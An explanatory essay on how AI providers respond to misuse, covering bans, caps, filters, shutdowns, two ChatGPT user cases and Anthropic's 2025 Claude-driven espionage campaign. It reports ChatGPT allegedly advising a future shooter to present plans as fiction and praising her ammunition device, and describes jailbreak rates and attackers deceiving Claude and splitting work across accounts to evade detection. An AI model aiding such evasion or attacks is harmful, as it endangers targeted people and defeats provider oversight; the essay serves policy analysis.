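# Suspending AI services after misuse: when providers should keep operating and when they should stop

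## What misuse is and what a provider can switch off

An AI provider is a company that runs an AI service and controls who can use it. OpenAI provides ChatGPT, for example, and Anthropic provides Claude. Most people use these services for ordinary things like writing and coding, but some use them to run scams, write malicious software or pose as other people online. A provider that discovers such misuse can ban the people responsible, limit or remove a feature, take the service offline for a country or for everyone, or carry on as before. Each option has drawbacks. A determined person may respond to a ban by opening another account, and taking the service offline hurts many people who did nothing wrong.

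### Misuse, malfunctions, jailbreaks and legal breaches

Misuse is when a person uses an AI system to cause harm or to break the law or the provider's rules. The term is slightly broader than "malicious use", which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses for causing harm on purpose. For example, reselling access to an account against the provider's terms is misuse even if the reseller doesn't want to hurt anybody.

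In June 2026 OpenAI described two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that it had banned for covert influence operations. One cluster produced social media comments and images about new data centers pushing up families' electricity prices. A worried resident could honestly post the same comments, and OpenAI called the debate legitimate. The misuse was the hidden campaign behind the comments, which is hard to detect from any single comment. So a provider often needs evidence about the accounts and their purpose as well as the text.

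In a malfunction, unlike in misuse, the system fails to work as its developer or user intended. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) mentions a mild case, in which OpenAI took down a tool for recognising AI-written text because it was not accurate enough. No user had done anything wrong, so OpenAI had no reason to ban anyone.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, the measures that stop it from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse or filtering its answers. Demonstrating a jailbreak shows that harm is possible, not that anyone has been harmed. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. That result is worrying, but nobody was harmed in the tests. A provider that learns of a new jailbreak has to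 guess how many people know about it and what they might do with it.

The provider can also break the law itself. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission investigated OpenAI's privacy and data security practices, a case O'Brien and colleagues mention. An investigation doesn't prove a violation, but if there was one, the company has to change how it handles people's data, because banning users won't fix the problem.

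Real incidents do not always fit neatly into these categories. *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), a taxonomy of tactics drawn from real cases, separates people who exploit what a system can do from people who attack the system itself. An attacker can deliberately cause a malfunction, and the provider then has to remove the attacker and repair the fault.

### Why some models can be withdrawn and others cannot

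A hosted service is an AI model that runs on computers the provider or its partners control. The user sends a request to those computers and gets back only the model's answer. Because the user never has a copy of the model, the provider can end access by no longer accepting requests.

An open-weight model, by contrast, is released as files that anyone can download and run. The files contain its weights, the numbers it learned in training and uses to compute every answer. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists monitoring use, limiting its rate, investigating abuse, updating safeguards, revoking access and discontinuing the model as things a host can do after release. The developer loses all of these powers over a downloaded copy. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases "one-directional", since a company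 can open a closed model later but cannot reverse that decision.

The developer also cannot rely on the safeguards it built in. A user with the files can retrain the model on examples of harmful help until it stops refusing, then share the altered version. People have already made thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

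A few partial controls remain. Sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take down the files, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misusers but not to motivated ones, who can find or keep another copy. O'Brien and colleagues point out that most large-scale AI deployments run on rented computing clusters, so the cloud company that owns the cluster may be able to identify a harmful deployment and turn it off. This works better for the biggest models than for small ones. Tse and colleagues note that serving and retraining the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, whereas a small model may run on a laptop without any cloud company knowing.

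Hosting a model helps a provider stop misuse only while the weights stay secret. When Meta released its Llama model in February 2023, researchers had to fill out a form to get it. According to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023), someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan a week later, so people could get the model without filling out the form.

### Five groups of measures

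In a 2023 paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, O'Brien and colleagues sorted the options for hosted models into five groups and called the measures "deployment corrections". The paper introduced this taxonomy, although its table draws heavily on an earlier list of safety controls by Toby Shevlane and colleagues. Later work, such as *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), repeats the groups and credits them to the 2023 paper.

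| Group | Measures in the paper |
|---|---|
| Limits on users | Blocking named people or groups; admitting only approved ones |
| Limits on frequency | Caps on prompts, on calls to other software, on the number of users or on the number of applications |
| Limits on capabilities or features | Filtering answers; shortening how much text the model can take in; resetting sessions; switching off customer retraining; training dangerous abilities out; limiting autonomous action |
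| Limits on use cases | Prohibiting high-stakes applications; offering narrower versions; limiting access to outside tools |
| Shutdown | Removing the model from the market; cutting power; destroying it; barring its return until an independent review approves |

The paper's main concern is catastrophe, meaning millions of deaths or severe disruption of society. Scams and fake comments fall outside that main concern, but the scheme still fits them fairly well because the tools are the same and the paper also mentions banning "individual problem users".

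A restriction is any limit short of suspension, such as banning users, capping use or disabling a feature. A suspension is the temporary withdrawal of a whole service or model from all users, or from all users in one country. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was suspended worldwide in June 2026. A shutdown is a withdrawal with no planned return. O'Brien and colleagues use "shutdown" for both temporary and permanent withdrawals, and in one of their hypothetical scenarios the company repairs its model and returns it to service.

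**Limits on users.** A ban stops people whom the provider has already identified. In principle it affects nobody else, but providers make mistakes. On 8 November 2026 a large number of ChatGPT users, including some who paid $200 a month, complained that OpenAI had deactivated their accounts. Some said they received no notice and lost access to chats and work built up over a long time, according to *ChatGPT突然大规模封号，包括付费用户* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. OpenAI's support account directed people to the appeal process without explaining the bans.

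Another Chinese report, 机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), found that complaints clustered among accounts that had shared logins or resold access, though some users denied doing either. It also described an earlier case: OpenAI banned a security researcher for "Cyber Abuse", then apologised and restored the account after 11 days. These reports show how a false positive (a harmless user or request that the provider blocks by mistake) can harm the person affected, but not how common false positives are, because the complaints come from users and OpenAI had published no total.

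Bans are also fairly easy to get round. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* that in August 2026 OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts it linked to a pro-Russian operation. The people behind the accounts had used VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from, to get past OpenAI's restrictions. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian operation that came back after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other models. A group like that can lose its ChatGPT accounts and continue the same harmful work with another tool, which is called displacement.

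A provider can also do the reverse of a ban and cut off everyone except a list of approved users. This is useful when the provider cannot tell who the attackers are, but every honest user who is not on the list loses access too. Attackers could also break into approved users' accounts. In one of the paper's scenarios, the company considers keeping approved customers connected but decides against it because it fears this would happen.

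**Limits on frequency.** A cap on prompts per hour slows down someone who wants ten thousand fake comments but does nothing about someone who needs a single dangerous recipe. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company that raises its hourly limit and then discovers that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, are running a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the old limit for everyone except approved safety-critical customers, and lifts it again several months later. In the meantime, the limit also restricts heavy but honest users, such as businesses that have built products on the model. Users can try to get around a cap by opening more accounts. 机器之心 reported that in early November 2026 OpenAI began to limit how many paid accounts could share one device or one payment card, which makes this harder but not impossible.

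**Limits on capabilities or features.** The provider changes what the service will do instead of restricting particular users. It might add a classifier, a separate AI system that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. This can stop one kind of harmful answer for every user, including misusers whom nobody has identified. But such limits also hinder people with a legitimate reason to ask, like a security researcher studying malware, and customers whose products rely on the feature. For example, if the provider reduces a model's maximum input length, every prompt above the new limit stops working.

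Filters are open to jailbreaks, and the test result above gives some idea of how badly. Suppose each attempt has the same chance *p* of getting through, and that attempts are independent. Then the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, the chance of success on each attempt, *p*, is about 6.7%. Safeguards that stop about 93% of individual attempts would therefore fail half the time against someone who tries ten times, and about 97% of the time against someone who tries fifty. Against someone who tries only twice, they would fail about 13% of the time. These figures assume that attempts are independent, but real attackers learn from their failures, so the figures understate the risk. They still show why a filter and a frequency cap work better together than separately. Switching a function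 off is more reliable, because no clever wording can restore access to a retraining service that the provider has stopped running.

**Limits on use cases.** A provider can forbid certain applications in its terms. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of high-stakes uses in which a failure could do serious harm. Such a rule burdens honest firms in that field. To enforce it, the provider must know who its customers are and what they are doing, and customers can lie about both. This is harder when people reach the model through another company's app, because the provider may not know who they are. OpenAI's usage policy of 20 November 2026, as 机器之心 described it before it took effect, restricts the use of OpenAI's models and outputs to train substitutes, and requires approval for companies that pass access on to others. The approval rule is partly an answer to the problem of hidden users. Some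 measures in this group are technical and depend less on trusting the customer. For example, a model with no web connection cannot browse the web.

**Shutdown.** Full withdrawal is the only measure that stops misuse of the hosted model when the provider does not know who is misusing it or how, but it also stops all legitimate use. O'Brien and colleagues warn that withdrawal can break products that other companies have built on the model, which in some industries could cause serious economic damage or loss of life. They recommend that these customers arrange in advance to fall back on an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

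Even withdrawing a model may not stop the misuse. If a partner company holds its own copy of the weights, the provider needs a contract that obliges the partner to switch off its copy too. Misusers can also move to a competitor's model or an open-weight one. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones, so withdrawing a leading model may delay misusers by months if no rival offers the same abilities, but by very little if one does.

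Some measures fit more than one group. In 2023 OpenAI blocked connections from Italy, which was technically a limit on users by location but was a suspension for people there. O'Brien and colleagues cite the block as evidence that companies already had some of these tools.

### Tay and Galactica

On 23 March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that based its replies on its conversations with users. Users found they could manipulate it, and it began posting inflammatory and offensive messages. Microsoft took it offline 16 hours after launch and blamed a deliberate attack by trolls.

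Meta's Galactica, a language model for science, had a different problem. Its training material included 48 million scientific papers, and Meta opened a public demo in November 2022. Users soon found that it wrote confident scientific text that was often false. *The Galactica AI model was trained on scientific knowledge*, an article in The Conversation by academics who asked the model about their own fields, reports that it attached the right buzzwords to the wrong details. Meta took the demo down after three days. Its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, complained that it was "no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it". That seems unfair to the critics, since many of the errors appeared when people asked for the scientific explanations that Meta had advertised. Joelle Pineau, who led AI research at the company, later told VentureBeat that Meta had acted so that people "were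 not misled into using it".

Meta withdrew only the demo of Galactica, and the code stayed available to anyone, as The Conversation pointed out at the time. Silicon UK's *Meta Galactica AI Model Suspended After Problems* quotes the word "paused", which suggests a suspension, but a year later Meta had moved on to Llama, so the pause was in effect a shutdown.

O'Brien and colleagues treat the withdrawals of Tay and Galactica as responses to malfunction, which fits Galactica better than Tay, where users caused the trouble on purpose. More usefully, they point out that Tay lasted hours and Galactica days, so hardly anyone had built anything on either, and switching them off caused little disruption. They worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw a model once many other products depend on it.

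For a service in that position, the provider has to settle three questions: how much to switch off, who decides, and what must be true before access returns. O'Brien and colleagues answer only the first in detail. They say that dividing authority is outside their paper's scope. They want an extremely high bar for restoring access to any model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure, but they list the specific requirements among the unsolved problems.

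## Banning one dangerous user: two ChatGPT cases

Banning one user has almost no effect on everyone else. It is harder to judge from someone's chats whether they are dangerous, and to decide whether to do anything besides banning them. OpenAI had to make both judgements about two ChatGPT users in the summer of 2025. One of them later killed eight people, and police arrested the other over bomb threats. People the two users harmed or threatened are now suing the company.

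### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, aged 18, killed her mother and younger brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then went to the local secondary school, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before shooting herself. OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT in June 2025.

OpenAI said it had found her account through automated tools and human investigation, according to CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy*. She had described scenarios involving gun violence. The Standard reported that about a dozen employees debated what to do. Some wanted to contact the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a post by Edelson PC, a law firm that is suing OpenAI in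 the California case below.

OpenAI's rule at the time was to refer a user to police if there was an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. According to 1News (2026), the company told reporters it had not identified credible or imminent planning. It also said that referring users too often could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced.

The parties disagree about who made the decision. Some of the lawsuits allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, overruled recommendations to alert the police. Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that OpenAI denies this. If the allegation is true, people responsible for the company's relations with governments and the public made the final decision on a question of safety.

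OpenAI has said that Van Rootselaar set up another account after the ban and kept using ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports OpenAI's defence that ChatGPT refused her over 1,800 times and urged her to seek professional help more than 500 times. The article also reports OpenAI's claim that, after a run of cautious answers, she complained about the newer updates and said she would use another AI model, and that her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%.

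OpenAI presents the figures as evidence that its safeguards worked, and they may have. But the updates she complained about date from autumn 2025, months after the ban, so she must have been using a later account. If she did switch to another model, the safeguards displaced her requests to where OpenAI could no longer see them. A count of refusals also leaves out the answers ChatGPT did give. The magazine Mother Jones, citing unnamed sources, reported that ChatGPT praised an ammunition device she had made with a 3D printer and later advised her on improving it.

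After the shooting, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), and in late February it wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. The letter described looser criteria for referral, which account for users who may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing "the target, means, and timing" in a chat. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. The Logic reported that the company also promised to set up points of contact with Canadian police.

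OpenAI wrote that under its new rule it would refer the account it banned in June 2025, but by then it knew that the user had committed murder. It would be more useful to know how many other users the rule catches, and how many of them are harmless. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that Solomon asked OpenAI to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the RCMP. A published count from such a review would help answer these questions.

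OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported. By September 2026 the victims and their families had brought 37 claims against OpenAI and Altman, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*, and the province sued the same month.

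On 3 December Jacqueline Scott Corley, a federal judge in California, refused to keep secret the chats quoted in the court papers, apart from narrow redactions. The parties were still arguing over the complete logs. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits. It did so weeks before a less redacted version of the court papers became public on 7 December, according to IT之家, a Chinese technology news site. As of 8 December the court had not decided whether OpenAI owed anyone a warning.

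### The stalking suit in California

On 9 April 2026 a woman in San Francisco, suing as Jane Doe, accused OpenAI of helping her ex-boyfriend stalk her. Edelson PC's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the man, a 53-year-old entrepreneur, came to believe through long use of ChatGPT that he had discovered a cure for sleep apnea and that powerful people were after him. It also alleges that he used ChatGPT to write dozens of fake psychological reports about her, with numerical scores, and sent them to her family, friends and colleagues.

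| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August 2025 | OpenAI bans the man for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. He appeals, and OpenAI rejects the appeal the same day | Complaint, quoting OpenAI's emails to him |
| 29 August 2025 | OpenAI restores the account and apologises | Complaint, quoting OpenAI's email |
| 13 November 2025 | Doe tells OpenAI that he is stalking her and asks for a permanent ban | Complaint, quoting her email |
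| 14 November 2025 | OpenAI's support team calls her report "extremely serious and troubling". She hears nothing more | Complaint, quoting the reply |
| January 2026 | Police arrest him. He faces four felony counts covering bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon | Complaint |
| 8 April 2026 | A criminal court, which had found him unfit to stand trial, orders his release because the state was late in moving him to a mental health facility | Complaint |
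| 8 April 2026 | OpenAI suspends the account | OpenAI's statement |
| 13 April 2026 | A judge orders that his accounts stay suspended until 6 May | Court order |

The emails are good evidence that OpenAI banned the man, upheld the ban and then reversed it, but not of its reasons. OpenAI wrote only that it had "incorrectly deactivated" his account. Doe alleges that a member of the safety team looked at chats with titles such as "Violence list expansion" and decided he could keep using ChatGPT. But she has not seen the chat logs. She knows the titles from a screenshot he sent her around 25 September, almost four weeks after OpenAI restored the account, so the chats may not have existed when somebody reviewed it.

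Another title in the screenshot, "Fetal suffocation calculation", probably refers to the man's theory that sleep apnea in pregnant women suffocates fetuses, though it sounds like a plan to kill. Law professor Eugene Volokh gives this reading in *Should Court Order OpenAI to Cut off ChatGPT Access*, and a list of files that the man sent to OpenAI supports it, because the list includes a document on that theory. So a reviewer may have been right that the original flag was wrong about weapons, even though the man was still a danger to Doe. A reviewer who checked only whether he was planning a mass killing could have missed the stalking.

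What happened in November is harder to excuse, because by then Doe had named the man, given his email address and explained how he was using ChatGPT against her. OpenAI said it suspended the account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The company may have meant the man's release, which the criminal court ordered that day, but if it meant the stalking, Doe's email contradicts its statement.

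Doe asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that lasts until a fuller hearing. She wanted OpenAI to cut off the man's access, prevent him from opening new accounts and notify her if he tried to use ChatGPT. On 13 April, Judge Harold Kahn of the San Francisco Superior Court ordered OpenAI to keep the accounts suspended until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by 17 April. Since OpenAI had already suspended the accounts, the order's main effect was to stop it from reversing its decision again.

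The order did not decide whether Doe's allegations are true or whether OpenAI was negligent. The published coverage includes no later ruling and does not give the result of the May hearing. Doe may struggle to prove that OpenAI caused the harm. Robert Tauler, a lawyer not involved in the case, called the causation "very attenuated" in Daily Journal's *Lawsuit claims OpenAI model fueled man's violent breakdown*.

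### From automated flag to police referral

Both cases began with an automated flag. Software scans chats for possible rule violations, and OpenAI sends chats about harming other people to what it calls "specialized pipelines", according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*. The software can miss a dangerous user who presents a plan as fiction. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT itself had suggested this trick to Van Rootselaar. The software can also flag a novelist, a frightened student or someone asking about the news.

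Human reviewers then read the chats. They can consider context that software misses, but they have only text. Sensible people can disagree about it, as OpenAI's employees did in June 2025. Reviewers may also be short of time. OpenAI warned the man in California that his appeal might take a while because of "a high volume of requests", then rejected it within the day.

If the reviewers decide that the user is dangerous, the provider can ban the account. This takes away a tool but doesn't change the person's intentions. The provider also stops seeing new messages, which might have contained a date or the name of a target. Losing that information isn't a good reason to keep helping someone plan an attack, but it is a reason to decide, when banning the account, whether to contact the police, since the provider will probably learn nothing more unless the user comes back.

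Appeals let users challenge mistakes, such as OpenAI's 11-day ban of a security researcher, but they can also let a dangerous person back in. The man in California got two opposite answers in two days, so at least one was wrong. A provider could reduce this risk by requiring a second reviewer and a written reason before it reverses a ban for violence. It could also attach outside complaints to the account's record, because it normally hears only from the user during an appeal. In this case, Doe knew the most about the danger, and her November email should have led OpenAI to reopen its August decision.

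After banning someone, the provider has to keep them out. OpenAI says it may ban a user's other accounts and try to detect new ones, in an April 2026 statement reposted by The AI Brief as *Our commitment to community safety*. A provider might compare payment cards, devices or phone numbers. Someone with a new email address and a borrowed laptop could get past such checks, while strict matching could lock out a sibling who uses the same computer.

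Referral to police is the last step, and the only one that can lead to someone checking on the person. The provider may not know the user's real name or where they live, so it may send the report to the wrong police force. It may also wait for a level of detail that users rarely give, a problem OpenAI says it has fixed. Some referrals will also send officers to people who were never going to hurt anyone.

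### Why most flagged users are harmless

Even a very accurate flag will mostly pick out harmless people if dangerous ones are rare enough. In this invented example, a service has 100 million users, and one in 100,000 is planning serious violence. The automated flag catches 95% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. Human reviewers then keep 90% of the flagged dangerous users on the list and clear 98% of the flagged harmless ones.

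| Group | Dangerous users | Harmless users | Share who are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| After the automated flag | 950 | about 100,000 | about 0.9% |
| After human review | 855 | about 2,000 | about 30% |

Fewer than one in a hundred flagged users is dangerous. The flag makes few mistakes per person, but there are so many harmless people that the mistakes add up. In general, if *b* is the share of users who are dangerous, *s* is the share of dangerous users that the flag catches and *f* is the share of harmless users that it flags, then the share of flagged users who are dangerous is

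*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

For half of the flagged users in this example to be dangerous, the flag could wrongly pick out only about one in 105,000 harmless users. That error rate is about a hundred times lower than that of the flag above, which was already very good.

Human review helps a lot, but about 70% of the people left on the list are still harmless, and the two steps together miss 145 dangerous users. About 2,000 people would unfairly lose their accounts if the provider banned everyone on the list, and police would make about 2,000 unnecessary visits if it reported everyone.

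The provider may still be right to report people on the final list. The list has about 2.3 harmless people for each dangerous one, so reporting everyone on it is worthwhile if a correct report does more than 2.3 times as much good as a mistaken one does harm. If police could prevent only one in ten of the planned attacks, preventing an attack would have to do about 23 times as much good as a mistaken report does harm. Reporting still seems reasonable when the attack is a school shooting and the mistake leads to an upsetting police visit, though some police visits to people in distress go much worse.

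Without human review, the same calculation gives about 1,050 instead of 23, and police would receive more than 100,000 names. So it makes sense to require more evidence for a referral than for human review. A provider also has to weigh the harm from false alarms against the harm from missed threats, so the fact that most referrals would be false alarms is not a sufficient objection. To do that well, the provider needs real figures in place of these invented ones, including how often police found a genuine threat after a report.

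### Should a provider have to warn someone?

OpenAI already chooses to refer some users to police. The lawsuits raise the question of whether the law should require a warning and make a company pay damages if it fails to give one. One reason to require a warning is that a provider may be the only one who has seen a threat, and banning the user leaves them as dangerous as before. A warning gives police a chance to look for weapons or lets the target take precautions. Doe's lawyers argue that OpenAI should have warned her and others because the man's chats named specific targets, although this claim relies on Doe's indirect knowledge of the chats.

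OpenAI replied in the Tumbler Ridge case that it does not have a psychotherapist's "special duty to warn", which applies when a patient seriously threatens a readily identifiable person. A provider is in a different position from a therapist, who has met the patient and can ask questions. The provider has text from millions of strangers, some of whom are joking or writing stories. In a lawsuit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI makes the related argument that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

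These replies are more convincing for the millions of chats that nobody at OpenAI reads than for the few that its staff have read and acted on. By the time a dozen employees are discussing whether to call the police, the company knows something about the user. The comparison with a therapist also fits Doe's case better, because she was a named person who had contacted OpenAI herself. Nothing made public about the June 2025 chats shows that Van Rootselaar had named a victim, so a duty modelled on the therapist's might not have covered her. The families need a broader duty to report a general danger to the police, which would also cover many more harmless users.

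Privacy is a serious objection to a broad duty to report. People tell ChatGPT things they would not tell anyone else, including violent thoughts they don't intend to act on. If they expect the company to tell the police, some will stop asking for help. A company that could be sued for failing to report, but rarely for reporting too much, would also have a reason to report almost everything. A duty limited to threats that a trained person has reviewed would reduce both problems.

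Judge Corley rejected OpenAI's privacy arguments in December, but she was deciding whether court papers should be public after the user had died. She found that OpenAI had not shown that the Stored Communications Act, a US law restricting the disclosure of people's electronic messages, applies to ChatGPT. She did not rule that a provider must read a living person's chats and pass them to the police.

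Free expression is mainly an objection to bans that a court orders. Volokh writes in *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) that OpenAI may choose to cut off a user without raising any problem under the First Amendment, the part of the US Constitution that protects speech. A court order to do so could raise one. The man in California was not a party to the case and had no chance to defend his access. At the hearing, OpenAI cited *Packingham v. North Carolina*, a Supreme Court case about keeping people off internet platforms, and argued that blocking him from all use of ChatGPT would be far too broad.

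Volokh asks whether a court could also order Google to close someone's Gmail account because he had used it for crime. The comparison is good because people also use ChatGPT for legitimate purposes such as work, study and medical questions. A court could answer part of the objection by hearing from the user, setting an end date and considering whether a narrower limit would protect the victim. Kahn's order did have an end date, three weeks away.

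A warning restricts the user much less than a ban does, since he can keep writing whatever he likes. In a case like Doe's, where a named person has reported threats and staff can check them against the account, it would be hard to object to a duty to review the report promptly and tell her about any threat they find. This duty would require no scanning beyond what OpenAI already does and would disclose the threat only to the person threatened and, if necessary, the police.

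## The 2025 espionage campaign: why Anthropic kept Claude running

In September 2025 Anthropic discovered that an organised group was using many Claude accounts at once to break into computer networks around the world. Anthropic banned the accounts and left Claude running for everyone else. When it disclosed the campaign on 13 November, it also explained why it would keep releasing models that people can misuse in this way.

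### What happened

The group used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software with little supervision. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It confirms "a handful" of successful break-ins, in which the attackers stole data. VentureBeat gives the number as four.

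Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and made a few important decisions in each operation, such as what to steal. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, but the attackers lied to it about who they were and what the work was for. Claude made mistakes that slowed them down. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret, so people had to check its results.

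An automated system flagged the activity in mid-September, and investigators spent ten days working out how far the campaign went. They banned accounts as they found them, warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. Anthropic also improved the classifiers it uses to detect hacking.

### How good the evidence is

Nearly all the public information about the campaign comes from Anthropic. The Stack collected several objections from security specialists, mainly that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise (technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other organisations can search for in their own networks). One specialist, who writes as djnn, added that outsiders could verify very little of Anthropic's report.

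The first version of the announcement also misstated the attack's speed. Anthropic wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this the next day to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second", which is hundreds of times slower. The Stack also recalls that in 2024 Anthropic's head of security, Jason Clinton, overstated a Claude model's ability to find complex security flaws. In the example he praised, the model had apparently invented both the flaw and the fix.

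Anthropic answered some of these objections a month later, when Logan Graham, who leads its team for testing dangerous abilities, testified under oath to Congress on 17 December. The transcript, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026), records that Anthropic had shared technical indicators privately with partners, including other AI companies. Graham also said Anthropic blamed a group sponsored by the Chinese state because the hidden network it used pointed to China, its targets matched China's known interests, and its operators kept Chinese office hours, taking breaks for lunch and national holidays.

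This is reasonable circumstantial evidence, although a careful group could imitate someone else's office hours. Private sharing also did not help organisations outside the arrangement. Anthropic has since become more open. Its next big threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), includes indicators for several hacking operations.

Who ran the campaign matters little to whether Anthropic should have suspended Claude, because a break-in does much the same damage whoever is behind it. Claude's share of the work matters more. If that share was well below 80%, as some sceptics suspect, the attackers depended on Claude less, and suspending it would have hindered them less. So the doubts about Anthropic's evidence, if right, mostly weaken the case for suspension.

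Anthropic's commercial interest is a separate problem. TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reports that some researchers saw the report as marketing, since a story about Claude's hacking skills also advertises how capable it is. Yann LeCun of Meta accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to get open-source models regulated out of existence. Meta also had an interest, because it released open-weight models.

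Anthropic would also have lost money by suspending Claude, and it advised security teams to use more AI, which it sells. In its favour, it voluntarily disclosed an embarrassing incident and described Claude's mistakes. Its financial interest does not make its conclusion wrong, but it was judging its own product and published no estimate of the benefits and harms it was weighing.

### The argument from defensive benefit

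In the announcement, Anthropic asks: if people can misuse AI models for attacks on this scale, "why continue to develop and release them?" It answers that the abilities that make Claude useful to attackers also make it crucial for defence.

Anthropic explicitly states only that the same abilities help both attackers and defenders. This justifies keeping a service running after an attack only if defenders benefit enough from access to outweigh the harm, and if bans and better detection can contain the misuse.

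**The same abilities serve defenders.** This premise is well supported. Defenders need to find the flaws that attackers would exploit so that they can repair them. Anthropic's investigators used Claude to analyse the large amount of data from this case. At the December hearing, Royal Hansen of Google described Big Sleep, an AI system that finds unknown flaws in software, and CodeMender, which repairs them. Big Sleep has found a critical flaw in SQLite, a major database program.

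However, the premise would also hold for a far more dangerous model. Almost any improvement in finding flaws helps both defenders and attackers, so a provider that relied on this premise alone would never have a reason to withdraw anything. The limit on when to keep a service running has to come from the other two premises.

It is much less certain that defenders gain enough to outweigh the harm, because a defender who finds a flaw still has to repair it. Michael Coates, a former head of security at Twitter, gave Congress figures from a 2025 Verizon study. Organisations fully repaired only about 54% of flaws in the devices that connect their networks to the internet, and the median repair took 32 days. Attackers can begin mass exploitation of flaws on a US government watch list in a median of five days. The medians cover different sets of flaws, so the gap is only a rough guide, but it suggests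 that finding flaws faster could help attackers first.

Hansen replies that defenders greatly outnumber attackers and can also use AI to make repairs faster. That may well be true of Google. Coates was more worried about hospitals, schools and small businesses, which often rely on slow manual processes and now face the kind of advanced attack that once came mostly from states and hit only select targets. Misuse of Claude can harm these organisations even if they have never used it for defence.

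Anthropic's later findings also count against the premise. Its September 2026 report describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents monitored whether security products had detected its malware, then rewrote it until they no longer did. Anthropic concluded that AI had shifted the burden back onto defenders. But threat reports are a biased sample because they leave out attacks that were prevented when somebody fixed a flaw in time. Nobody has published a count of both successful and prevented attacks, so the overall balance between attackers and defenders is unknown.

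Even if defenders gain more than attackers, that is a reason to give access to defenders, not to everyone. Anthropic could in principle have limited Claude's hacking-related abilities to approved security teams. But a volunteer who maintains free software, or the only IT worker at a small hospital, is also a defender and might never be approved.

Anthropic also left most of what people use Claude for out of its argument. Graham told Congress that Claude serves millions of Americans, from large companies and government agencies to small businesses. A suspension would have interrupted their programming, research and other ordinary work. These benefits are unrelated to cyber defence, but including them makes the case for keeping Claude running stronger than the one Anthropic made.

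**Bans and better detection can contain the misuse.** Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but only after some of the damage was done. It detected the campaign within two weeks of the first attack it could confirm. Graham said the group hid where it was connecting from and spread the work over many accounts, so that each piece looked harmless.

In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*, Rob Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, calls this a fast response given how hard the campaign was to detect. But he also points out that two weeks is a long time when an AI system is doing the attacking. Lee cites an attack speed that Anthropic had already corrected, but his objection still holds at the corrected rate of a few requests per second, which no human hacker could match.

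A ban also comes too late for organisations the attackers have already broken into. Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed its access to other teams, who could continue spying without Claude. Suspending Claude would not have removed those teams either. The victims needed a prompt warning so they could find the intruders and lock them out.

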